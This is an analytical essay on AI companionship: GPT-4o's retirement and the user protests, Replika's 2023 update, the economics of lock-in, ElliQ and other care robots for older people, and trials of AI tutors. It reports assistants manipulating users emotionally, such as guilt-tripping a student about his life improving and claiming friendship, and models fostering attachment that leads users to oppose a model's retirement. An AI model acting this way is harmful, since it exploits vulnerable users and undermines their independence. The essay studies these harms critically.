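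OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, tell them not to flatter users. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting people's ties to the real world, which discourages replies that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

These commitments address the right problem, because they forbid some of the behavior that an engagement metric would reward. But they are harder to keep than to write, since a company may forbid flattery in one document and still train its models on feedback from people who enjoy being flattered. Both sets of rules cover general assistants, so they don't bind the companies that run PolyBuzz or Talkie.

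Little independent evidence shows whether the developers keep these promises. OpenAI has published results from tests of how its models respond to signs of emotional reliance, but the company wrote both the rules and the tests. The finding that 11 models affirm people 50% more than humans do is independent, but it dates from October 2025, which is too early to show whether the newer rules have worked.

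*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* gives some reason for doubt. Six of the 16 people interviewed had their relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When one man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it answered that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A woman who used both Claude and Gemini said that one of them had ended an essay by thanking its "human partner," and that when she brought this up, it asked whether she would be willing. These exchanges may be older than the rules, and users often tell an assistant to play a lover. Still, OpenAI says it wants to prevent replies like the one to the man, which make a student feel guilty about his life improving.

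Outsiders could easily check much of this. They could send every new model the same farewells and confessions of loneliness, some after weeks of conversation with a character the user had set up, and publish the replies. Finding out how companies decide which models to release would be harder, because only the companies have their test results. The best evidence would be a company finding that a model raised engagement but refusing to release it because it was bad for users. OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update comes close, but people were already using the update and complaining about it publicly.

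## What users depend on when a company owns the companion

A company's power to withdraw a flattering model also lets it withdraw one that people love. Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* that companion companies sell continuity. A woman who renews her subscription is paying to keep talking to the character she has already told about her divorce. She can end the arrangement by not paying, but the company can also end it by replacing the AI model behind the character, changing what the character may say or closing the app.

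In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, Cheong (2026) considers whether the law should let people marry AI companions, and objects that the company would always be part of the relationship. Even a perfectly reliable companion would depend on corporate policy and continued payments, which makes the relationship "a subscription rather than a bond tested by time."

Human care can also depend on a company. An agency that sends an aide to an old man's house can end the visits, but the aide can still phone him afterward. A Replika character can contact people only through Replika.

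### Who copes when something goes wrong

In November 2025, Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some used companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Kindroid, and others used general assistants such as ChatGPT. One described a model change as the companion "being ripped out of my arms." Another spent a stressful week trying to get a companion back after a Kindroid update.

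The users mostly had to protect themselves. One regularly reminded himself that he was talking to a language model. Another, whose Nomi character kept bringing up a sexual fetish, tried every fix suggested on Reddit and finally deleted the character. This user said that when people reported such problems on the company's forums, the lead developer suggested that they had prompted the behavior themselves. A third filed a disability complaint against OpenAI and had heard nothing after more than a month.

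Eom and colleagues conclude that companies decide what happens to a companion, while responsibility for dealing with the consequences falls on users. They recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companionship, so they missed people who had quit after a bad experience, and they didn't hear the companies' side. The interviews therefore can't show how often companies dismiss complaints. But there is little doubt that companies have control, and users seem increasingly aware of it. Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, analyzed 3,383 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 by people describing romantic relationships with AI, and found that discussion moved away from intimacy and toward company policies and technical problems.

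### Replika in 2023

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka, which owns Replika, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. The company strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere, including adults who had paid for it. Characters that used to flirt now answered, "let's change the subject." On March 24, Luka let anyone who had joined before February 1 return to the earlier version.

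*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 posts in Replika's Reddit communities from the weeks before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. The share mentioning refunds rose from 0.1% to 3.3%, and the share mentioning mental health problems from 0.13% to 0.65%. The researchers also read 100 of the later posts that software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, the user blamed the complete loss of the companion. Upset users are more likely to post, so these figures don't show what proportion of all users were grieving.

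The researchers then asked 320 users of various companion apps to imagine an update. On a 100-point scale, expected mourning averaged 8 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but users could switch back. In a similar experiment, some people imagined an upgrade that let their companion love hundreds of other users at once. They agreed that this version was more capable, but their expected mourning averaged 40, compared with 14 for no change. These imagined reactions suggest that a company can damage users' relationships with their companions even by making the product more capable.

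### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model and removed the older model for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days. Protests began within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from that period. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for things like work. One user said a companion named Rui could not survive the switch: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

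That September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models during an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen a specific one. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now offered more warmth and more ways to customize their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

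OpenAI's figure of 0.1% makes the group sound smaller than it was. It could mean hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. The percentage also counted free users, who couldn't choose GPT-4o. Subscribers paid at least $20 a month for access and had to select the model again for each new chat.

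According to the same report, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were retiring GPT-4o partly because they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm, a reason the company left out of its announcement. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control* notes that a California judge had consolidated thirteen lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT. But some users credited the model with saving their lives. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* quotes a man named Estrella, who said it had helped him manage chronic pain and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents.

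*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #Keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent. Users asked for compensation or similar redress in only about 1% of the posts that made a demand. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, so most of the people who lost GPT-4o may have felt differently or moved on.

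Users who switched from GPT-4o to a newer model could lose that one too. OpenAI had said that feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It then retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after retiring GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

### When the bond is the product

Eom and colleagues think that a company like Luka, which sells companionship, has more reason to preserve users' relationships than a company like OpenAI, which sells an assistant that some people bond with. They think this holds even when outsiders press Luka to change its content. A company like OpenAI may end relationships for unrelated reasons, such as the cost of running old models.

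The two cases fit this account only partly. OpenAI reversed its first decision within days, whereas Luka took seven weeks and restored the old version only for existing users. But OpenAI could go ahead in February 2026 because, by its own count, this affected one user in a thousand. Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their characters, according to De Freitas and colleagues, so Luka could hardly ignore them.

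A company that loses money when users' bonds with its companions break can also profit by making it harder for users to leave. A company that sells a general assistant depends less on those bonds, so a lonely user may be safer from exploitation with its product but more likely to lose her companion to a routine product decision.

### How lock-in raises the price

Lock-in means that a customer stays because leaving has become costly. In the earlier example, a companion was worth 16 to a woman whose outside option was worth 6, so a company charging a flat fee could ask for at most 10. Suppose that over the next year her friendships lapse, and her outside option falls to 2. The company can now charge 14:

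16 − 2 = 14

At the highest price she would accept, she used to be left with 6 and now has 2. The companion has not improved, so the company's extra 4 comes entirely from her loss.

A flat fee doesn't remove the company's incentive to foster dependence, because when a user's alternatives to the companion get worse, the fee she will tolerate rises by the same amount. The company could gain just by leaving in place a feature that isolates her, since fixing it would cost money and make her more likely to cancel.

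In practice, companies mostly charge everyone the same prices and can't see how many friends a customer has. But a locked-in customer will also put up with worse service. If the fee stayed at 10, the companion's value could fall from 16 to 12 before she had a reason to leave. The company could add advertisements or switch her to a cheaper model and still keep her.

Competition could protect her, depending on what she can take with her. Suppose a rival offers an equally good companion for 5, but 4 of the 16 points come from her history with her current one. After paying for the rival's companion, she gets 11 if she can take that history with her and 7 if she can't.

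| Her situation | Best alternative | Most the present company can charge | What she is left with at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees her friends, no rival app | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Friendships have lapsed, no rival app | 2 | 14 | 2 |
| Friendships have lapsed, rival app without her history | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Friendships have lapsed, rival app with her history | 11 | 5 | 11 |

In her dealings with the company, a good competing companion can therefore make up for the friendships she has lost, though it doesn't bring her friends back. The example also doesn't show that companions cause friendships to lapse. The year-long studies found only small associations and couldn't establish what caused them.

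### Notice and portable memories

The easiest remedy is to warn people. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice in 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) recommends gradual rollouts, clear retirement schedules and a period when both the old and new models are available. Companies can publish such schedules. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, for example, lists the earliest date each current Claude model might retire, which is February 5, 2027, for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, Vidler and Middleweek (2026) go further and say developers should consider users' relationships before changing a system.

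Advance notice gives people time to say goodbye and look for a replacement, but it doesn't provide one. In Wu's data, posting peaked around GPT-4o's final retirement, which OpenAI had announced, rather than its sudden removal the previous August. A long notice period also keeps a model running when the company may have good reason to shut it down quickly.

Exporting memories would make it easier to leave, and some of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed said they would consider switching if they could keep their conversations. But exports can work badly, as recent events in China show. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天*, a Chinese article about people who lost AI lovers, reports that at least two major platforms removed user-made companions on July 15, 2026, the day new national rules took effect. One graduate student had seen the announcement on July 3. Her platform let users take screenshots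 or move selected chats to a separate app, but she couldn't transfer any because somebody else had created the character. Other users exported records of more than a million characters of text and loaded them into programs on their own computers.

Portability would probably help people attached to a shared history more than those attached to a particular model's manner. A complete export wouldn't satisfy the person who said that Rui was not Rui without GPT-4o. Lai argues that people protested instead of switching partly because they didn't think their companion could exist anywhere else. Handing over years of intimate conversation to a company with poor security is also dangerous, and those conversations contain secrets about friends and relatives who never agreed to the transfer.

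### Keeping the old model

Continued access would help people who want the same model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. The company explains in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that it made no such promise for later models because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promises to store the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every released model for at least as long as the company exists. Storing the weights makes it possible to bring a model back later, but doesn't let users talk to it in the meantime.

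Safety is a stronger objection than cost to keeping GPT-4o available. If the model encouraged some users' delusions or suicidal thoughts, keeping it would endanger the people who wanted it most. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes their attachment itself a safety concern. That may be right, but a company could use the same argument to dismiss any complaint about retiring a model.

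OpenAI's conduct also makes it hard to know how much safety counted in its decision to retire GPT-4o. It left the model available through its API, which developers use to build their own products. The model is due to leave the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). OpenAI may have considered developers less vulnerable, but *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were already building their own versions before the February retirement. A company that retires a companion for safety reasons should publish its evidence, so that users can tell whether the model was dangerous or had merely become expensive.

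### Open weights and loyalty

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company can take it away. In October 2026, a #Keep4o supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI release GPT-4o's weights while keeping its training data and methods private. BlueBeba compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. At least two of the people Eom and colleagues interviewed already ran models on their own machines.

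Releasing the model would end the company's control over it, including its ability to fix mistakes. OpenAI couldn't recall a released copy of GPT-4o or stop people from removing its safeguards, and a user in crisis would have nobody to complain to. Many people also lack the computer or the skill to run a large model, so they would probably pay another company to host it.

A duty of loyalty would leave the company in control but restrict how it used that control. Trustees and lawyers have this duty and must put the interests of the people they serve ahead of their own. A companion company under the same duty couldn't profit from a user losing friends, even if she were willing to pay more as a result.

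A duty of loyalty is hard to interpret when a user's wishes conflict with her welfare. Estrella thought retiring GPT-4o was evil, while officials at OpenAI thought newer models were safer for people like him, and both could claim to be defending users' interests. A broad duty might even give companies a respectable excuse for decisions they made to save money. Courts could more easily enforce a narrower duty that forbids specific acts, such as training a companion to discourage users from seeing their friends.

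## Care of older people

A duty of loyalty is even harder to define when the user isn't the customer. New York State gives older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop robot from the Israeli firm Intuition Robotics. Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes, offers it to eligible people in Washington State, according to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026). A daughter might lease one for her father. In each case, someone other than the user decides whether the robot is worth its price.

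### When somebody else pays

Sandel worries about how buying companionship changes the buyer. When the state gives a woman a robot, the buyer is an official, so the worry applies to him instead. He has to compare companionship for hundreds of people with hot meals and rides to the doctor, probably by cost and survey scores. This is commodification in the second sense, because he treats companionship as replaceable by anything of equal worth. It is also ordinary budgeting, and an official who refused to make such comparisons would waste money that could have paid for meals.

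Greg Olsen, who heads the New York State Office for the Aging, considers ElliQ cost-effective compared with other ways of helping older people (WAMC, 2023). His agency's average client is 83 and has a low income and several chronic conditions (Fortune, 2023). The agency tries to keep such people from needing publicly financed care (Fortune, 2022). The table shows what different payers are likely to reward.

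| Who pays | What the payer can easily see | What the seller gains by doing | Main risk to the older person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older person | Whether she enjoys using it | Keeping her subscribed | It comforts her but leaves her isolated |
| Her family | Whether she seems safe and content | Reassuring her children | They call and visit less |
| A public agency | Usage, survey scores and cost | Producing figures that justify the budget | Heavy use counts as success even if it replaces people |
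| An insurer | Medical claims | Reducing hospital stays | The insurer drops a robot that comforts her but saves no money |

Intuition Robotics has adapted its sales pitch to these payers. In Fierce Healthcare's *New York program will provide companion robot ElliQ to hundreds*, chief executive Dor Skuler said that partnerships with state governments were a strategic focus because many older people live on fixed incomes. The firm developed ElliQ to relieve loneliness, but in Washington it calls the robot a "Smart Care Device." ElliQ's brochure for Medicaid recipients lists medication reminders, blood pressure tracking and exercises.

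A public payer's interests may match the user's better than a subscription firm's do. If the state will have to pay for a user's nursing home once she can't manage alone, it benefits when she stays well, including by seeing friends. But the state can count her conversations with ElliQ much more easily than it can count her friends.

An older person who gets an ElliQ robot from the state can stop talking to it, but she can't use the money the state spends on it for something else. The state could learn a lot by offering people a choice between ElliQ and visits from an aide that cost the same. If most chose the visits, their satisfaction with a free robot would be a poor reason for the state to keep buying it.

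### ElliQ in New York

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp with a screen beside it. It starts conversations several times a day, reminds people to take their pills, plays games and makes video calls. It can't move around or lift anyone, but it can call for help. When Dorothy Elicati, a widow in her eighties, fell in her TV room, ElliQ heard her and dialed her neighbor and then her daughter in another state.

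The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024), reprinted from The New York Times, put the robots' cost to the state at about $700,000 a year. The agency had handed out roughly 900 in two years, so each robot cost about $778 a year, or $65 a month. This is close to the private lease price of $50 to $60 a month plus a $250 enrollment fee. The true cost per user was probably higher, since some of the robots may no longer have been in use. At $35 an hour, $65 a month would buy about 26 minutes of an aide's time each week.

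The agency's best-known result, a figure of 95%, has been reported in two very different ways. The Star reported that 95% of users called the robot helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being. According to WAMC, Olsen described a 95% reduction in loneliness. A user whose loneliness fell from 10 to 9 on a ten-point scale could say that ElliQ had helped, but a 95% reduction would take her from 10 to 0.5.

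The figure comes from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, according to *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024). The paper, which Skuler coauthored, also reports a survey of users from 15 programs in the United States and Canada. Of the 278 people approached, 173 answered. Among those who answered, 80% said they felt less lonely with the robot there, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. Even if none of the people who didn't answer felt less lonely, about half of those approached did.

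However, the survey had no comparison group. Elicati got her robot in the months after her husband of 65 years died, and some of her grief would probably have eased without it. The survey also didn't include people who gave up on ElliQ within a month. ElliQ asked the survey questions, and a user who thinks of the robot as a friend might not want to tell it that it hasn't helped.

By September 2023, the state had delivered just over 300 of a planned 834 robots. If officials had drawn lots to decide who got one first, they could have surveyed the people still waiting and compared the two groups. Broadbent and colleagues themselves call for randomized trials. A study of ElliQ at the University of Texas Medical Branch was still recruiting in October 2026 (UTMB, 2026).

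### Seals and speakers

Researchers have tested Paro, a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, more rigorously. Paro responds to touch and sound but doesn't talk. In 2013, Hayley Robinson and colleagues reported a 12-week trial with 40 residents of a New Zealand care home. Residents who spent time with Paro became less lonely than those who carried on with their normal activities. They also talked to one another about the robot, so some of the benefit may have come from those conversations.

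A larger Australian trial by Wendy Moyle and colleagues, published in 2017, divided 415 people with dementia in 28 care homes into three groups. One group got Paro for 15 minutes three times a week, another got a Paro with its robotic features switched off, effectively a soft toy, and the third got their usual care. Over ten weeks, the working Paro held people's attention better than the switched-off one. Only the working Paro gave people more pleasure than usual care did, though both versions reduced how often people showed no emotion. The working Paro had no clear advantage over the switched-off one in mood or agitation, so some of the comfort may have come from having something to hold.

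New York has given out 24,000 robotic pets in a similar but much larger program. Audacy's *‘Epidemic of loneliness’* reports that 70% of users became less lonely. A comparison with ordinary stuffed cats would help show how much of that change was due to the robotics.

Trials of conversational AI with older people are still small. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, a 2026 review, found eight randomized trials with 611 participants in total. Only three measured loneliness, with 95 people using AI and 95 in control groups. On average, loneliness was 0.67 standard deviations lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 2.57 lower to 1.23 higher. Because that range includes both a very large benefit and serious harm, we can conclude almost nothing from the combined result about whether these products work. The results of the three trials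 also differed much more than chance would explain.

Two other studies are more encouraging but have weaker designs. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people who lived alone and used smart speakers. Frequent use was associated with reduced loneliness two months later, but people who were already becoming less lonely may have used the speakers more. In a 12-week study, 50 older people who lived alone with chronic pain used a voice assistant twice a day. Loneliness fell significantly in the group with a more elaborate routine, and depression fell in both groups, but the study had no comparison group without the assistant.

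Companionship may also be too narrow a test of AI's value to older people. *From digital companionship to capability building* argues that many of them want AI for learning, creativity or everyday problems rather than for company. An 80-year-old who uses a chatbot to draft a complaint to her landlord benefits in a way that a loneliness survey wouldn't measure.

### Tasks and the company that comes with them

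An aide who helps a man into his wheelchair also asks how he slept. Gui would call their conversation a relational good, produced while the aide does the task of lifting him. Having a machine take over a task can separate it from the conversation, and the results depend on the task.

A wearable lifting aid supports a care worker's back while she moves a resident, so she is still in the room and may be less exhausted. A medication reminder can replace a phone call from a daughter who would have asked about more than the pills. A bed sensor tells staff when a resident has got up or fallen, so they don't need to look in on him. This avoids waking him if he's asleep, but if he's awake and lonely, the check may have been the only conversation he'd have had that afternoon.

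Suppose an aide checks on a resident ten times a day, and each check takes six minutes, two of which they spend chatting. If a sensor makes six of the checks unnecessary, the aide saves 36 minutes and the resident loses 12 minutes of conversation. He gets more conversation than before only if she spends more than 12 of the saved minutes talking with him, which she can't do if the nursing home uses all 36 to cut her hours or give her more residents.

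Robots can also create work. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which staff had to maintain robots, solve technical problems and help residents use them. Nursing staff generally welcomed help with heavy or indirect tasks but worried about machines taking over bathing, feeding and companionship. Family caregivers surveyed in Hungary similarly valued help with movement, daily tasks and emergency calls but were more hesitant about feeding and personal care.

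### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

The best evidence on how robots affect nursing home staff comes from Japan. Eggleston and colleagues studied 857 nursing homes there in 2017, when 26% used some kind of robot. Monitoring robots were the most common, used by 15% of homes, and only 3% had communication robots, so the study is mainly about robots that do tasks.

Homes that buy robots may be better run to begin with, so the researchers used differences in how many robots Japan's prefectures, its regional governments, planned to subsidize. Subsidies typically covered half the price of a robot, up to about $1,000. Robots were easier to get in some prefectures than in others, so comparing similar homes across prefectures could show how robots affect staffing. This works only if the subsidies affected staffing solely through the robots. The researchers found no significant differences in local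 labor markets that would explain which prefectures offered subsidies.

By this method, robots led homes to employ 28% more care workers and 39% more nurses. A simple comparison of homes with and without robots showed a difference of only 3% to 8%. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem.

Those numbers are headcounts, not hours worked. The average home had 42 care workers, so 28% more would be about 12 people. All the growth was among staff on flexible, often part-time contracts. The homes' revenue didn't rise significantly, and a home can't easily pay 12 more people out of the same revenue, so many of the added workers probably worked short shifts or took over hours from regular employees. Eggleston and colleagues accept that total staffing may not have changed. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that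 robots lowered regular nurses' monthly wages, which they interpreted as a sign of lighter work.

More part-time staff could be good for the workers but bad for some residents. A man with dementia who trusts one aide to wash him may not accept five aides who each come on a different day. Better retention would help him, though, because the aide he trusts would be less likely to quit. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

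Surveys from 2020 and 2022 found a much smaller increase in staff. According to a Cato Institute research brief by three of the same researchers, doubling a home's monitoring robots from an average of 7.7 was associated with 3% more caregiving staff, or about 1.2 people. Homes with more robots used fewer restraints and had fewer cases of bedsores, though robots that helped residents move around were associated with more falls. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) concludes that workers shifted their effort toward "human touch" tasks. That would be a good outcome, but we can't tell how much time staff spent talking with residents from the fact that robots did more of the lifting.

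Some evidence suggests that monitoring robots reduce staff visits. In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used the robots said they entered residents' rooms less often as a result, and 42% said the robots reduced psychological strain. The title of Shorenstein APARC's *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 2017 data included no direct measure of quality. Residents could become lonelier even in a home where bedsores declined.

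### The charge of deception

*In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), by Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow, makes the best-known case against care robots. The Sparrows argued that a robot has no concern for anyone, so an old person who feels cared for by one is mistaken. People want to be cared for, not merely to believe that they are. If a robot comforts someone only by creating that false belief, they argued, giving it to her for comfort is wrong, however happy it makes her. They also expected cost-cutting to lead to robots replacing staff, and pointed out that even a cleaner's visit can be valuable human contact.

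Elicati seems to understand that ElliQ is a machine. She called it "the closest thing to a human that I could have in my home." She also said that it makes her feel cared for, and Sparrow and Sparrow would object to that feeling even in someone who knows she owns a machine. Their argument is less convincing here, because an adult can enjoy a robot's friendly greeting without holding a false belief about it, just as people cry at films without believing that anyone has died.

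The objection is stronger when the machine makes false claims. Skuler said that Intuition Robotics designed ElliQ not to look human and that the robot regularly reminds users it isn't a person. Yet it once told Elicati that it thought they were friends now and asked to call her Peanut, which delighted her. A user with dementia might remember the claim of friendship and forget the reminder. A soft toy or a silent robotic seal can also comfort such a user without making false claims.

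Some people would find the nickname patronizing. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports studies in which older people considered unprompted talk from robots intrusive, rude or a threat to their independence. Broadbent and colleagues found that ElliQ best suited people who lived alone and didn't consider themselves socially active. A public agency that gives the same robot to everyone over a certain age will annoy many of them.

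### What caregivers lose

In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asks what happens to people who stop giving care. Someone who looks after a frail parent learns to notice distress, to be patient even when the parent isn't, and to accept that they will need help themselves one day. Vallor thinks people develop these capacities mostly by caring for others, so a son who leaves all of his father's care to a machine may lose the chance to develop them, even if his father is just as comfortable.

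This objection differs from Sandel's because it would apply even to a free robot that cared for the father perfectly. It also doesn't depend on deception. But Vallor doesn't want families to do everything themselves. Caregivers who are exhausted or badly supported can become resentful and stop noticing what the other person needs. She accepts that robots could help such people to keep caring, so it matters which tasks the robots do. A robot that lifts the father at four in the morning may leave his son with enough patience for breakfast, but one that keeps the father company at breakfast takes away the part of the care the son could most easily have done.

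Vallor's claim is plausible, but the evidence here doesn't test it. The Japanese studies counted workers, and the ElliQ surveys covered only the people who received the robots. To test it, researchers would also have to follow sons and daughters, recording how often they visited and how well they understood what their parents needed. Vallor's argument can also obscure the interests of paid caregivers. Even if caregiving builds character, that doesn't justify making an aide with a bad back keep lifting people. Folbre and Nelson's work on paid care would suggest that it doesn't justify low pay either.

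### An empty room

Defenders of care robots reply that Sparrow and Sparrow compare the robot with a devoted visitor when the real alternative is often nobody. According to *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, about one in four older people worldwide are socially isolated. Monica Perez, one of the first East Coast users of the robot ElliQ, had moved to a town with no close friends or family nearby and often spent weeks alone in her apartment. The robot didn't replace a visitor or take away a relative's chance to become more patient. When she told it that she missed her friends, it suggested a video call.

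For someone like Perez, this reply seems right. A little false cheer does little harm if it helps her get through a month without human company, particularly if the robot encourages her to call people. But an older person can be alone because nobody is available, because her children assume she's fine, or because the state has cut the visits she used to get. The robot doesn't worsen the first situation, but it could help cause the other two.

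New York's budget gives little sign that ElliQ has replaced human services. Olsen (2025) told legislators in February that the governor's proposed budget included $45 million for older people's unmet needs, such as help at home. The robots' reported annual cost is less than 2% of that. But the state may be missing effects within families, because its published results don't show whether users' relatives visited more or less after the robot arrived.

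An agency that buys hundreds of robots can find this out, and it has more bargaining power than a lonely subscriber. It could require the seller to test whether users see fewer people once they have the robot, to stop the robot from claiming to be a friend, and to give a year's notice before withdrawing it. It could also keep paying for an aide's visits after a sensor has made them unnecessary for safety, and tell the aide that she is there to talk.

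## Tutoring

Teaching, like care, combines a task with a relationship. The task is instruction, which includes explaining fractions, finding the mistake and choosing the next problem. Schools can test whether instruction worked, and tutors can sell it by the hour. The relationship can also motivate a student, who may do his homework because his teacher knows what he is capable of, expects it of him and will notice if he hands in nothing.

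Families paid private tutors and schools paid teachers long before AI, so AI tutors are not putting a price on instruction for the first time. They are more likely to change how much human teaching schools and families buy. Pupils could then lose the attention that comes with human teaching. A schoolteacher's pupils, for example, mostly don't pay for her attention, so she can give her lunch break to whoever needs it most.

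A trial in five British schools gives some idea of what human tutors add. Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi describe it in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). An AI model drafted messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and expert tutors could edit them before sending. The tutors sent about three-quarters of the messages unchanged. Of their edits, 44% changed the pacing, often because a pupil was fed up with questions, and about 20% changed the tone or persona. One tutor liked to greet a returning pupil with "Oh Sarah, it's you again," which the model couldn't do because it had no record of earlier sessions.

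Developers can easily add such a record, but Sarah might not be as pleased if software remembered her. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that the platform presented the tutor to pupils as human, so this trial can't show whether she would be.

### Practice scores and unaided scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a 2023 field experiment at a large Turkish high school. It involved nearly 1,000 pupils and four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost. Some pupils practiced with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some with a version that gave hints designed by teachers, and some without AI. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the hint version raised them by 127%. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils who had used the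 ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practiced without AI.

The hint version avoided this harm, but its pupils did only about as well on the unaided exam as those without AI. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning. Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

An experiment at Harvard the same year had a much better result. Gregory Kestin and colleagues taught physics students one lesson in an active class, where students work on problems together, and another through an AI tutor built for the course. They report in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* that students learned significantly more in less time with the tutor. Gains with the tutor were roughly double those from the class. The tutor encouraged students to try a problem before revealing the answer, and Kestin had given it the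 feedback notes he planned to use in class, according to KQED.

Kestin's students took the test immediately after each lesson, so the experiment doesn't show how much they remembered later. It also compared single lessons, so it can't show how a teacher's expectations affect a student over a year. The Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that the researchers suggested using AI to introduce material so that class time could go to projects and group work.

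### The trials of 2026

Two large university trials published within weeks of each other reached opposite results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, such as practice tutors and simulated clients. Students' scores on exams taken without AI rose by about a third of a standard deviation, although the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a trial at the University of Maryland, which randomly assigned instructors to add the university's own AI assistant to their courses. Grades fell by about as much as exam scores rose in the first trial.

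Li and colleagues credit their result to giving instructors control. That is plausible, but the Maryland instructors had some control too, since they chose the assistant's course materials and whether it taught directly or coached. Students may have used the tools differently. In Li's trial they most often valued practice and exam preparation, while at Maryland only 11% of requests were for that and 74% were for information, explanations or solutions. Instructors who designed new activities may also have taught better in other ways, so AI may not explain all of Li's result. Final grades at Maryland may have included some of the online work that students skipped, in which case the grades overstate the loss of learning.

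Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on unaided tests that day and a week later. The gains lasted among students who used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. But students chose how to use it, and only 9% of AI users, probably fewer than ten people, had it write for them.

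Every student in a Python course in Taipei had the same AI tutor, which withheld answers until they had made a real effort. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, gave half of them problems in a fixed order. For the rest, an algorithm estimated each student's mastery, partly from their chats and code edits, and chose the difficulty of their next problem. This second group did better on a written exam. Good human tutors also make this kind of judgment, and here software made it without anyone getting to know the student.

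*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Handshake AI, provides the closest comparison between AI and human tutors. Students took a test modeled on the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos before taking a second test. Human and AI tutors raised scores by about the same amount overall, though the results for verbal questions were less conclusive. But the researchers excluded students who made little effort or kept switching tabs, who may be the ones who most need a person watching. An hour also gives a student and tutor little time to form a relationship.

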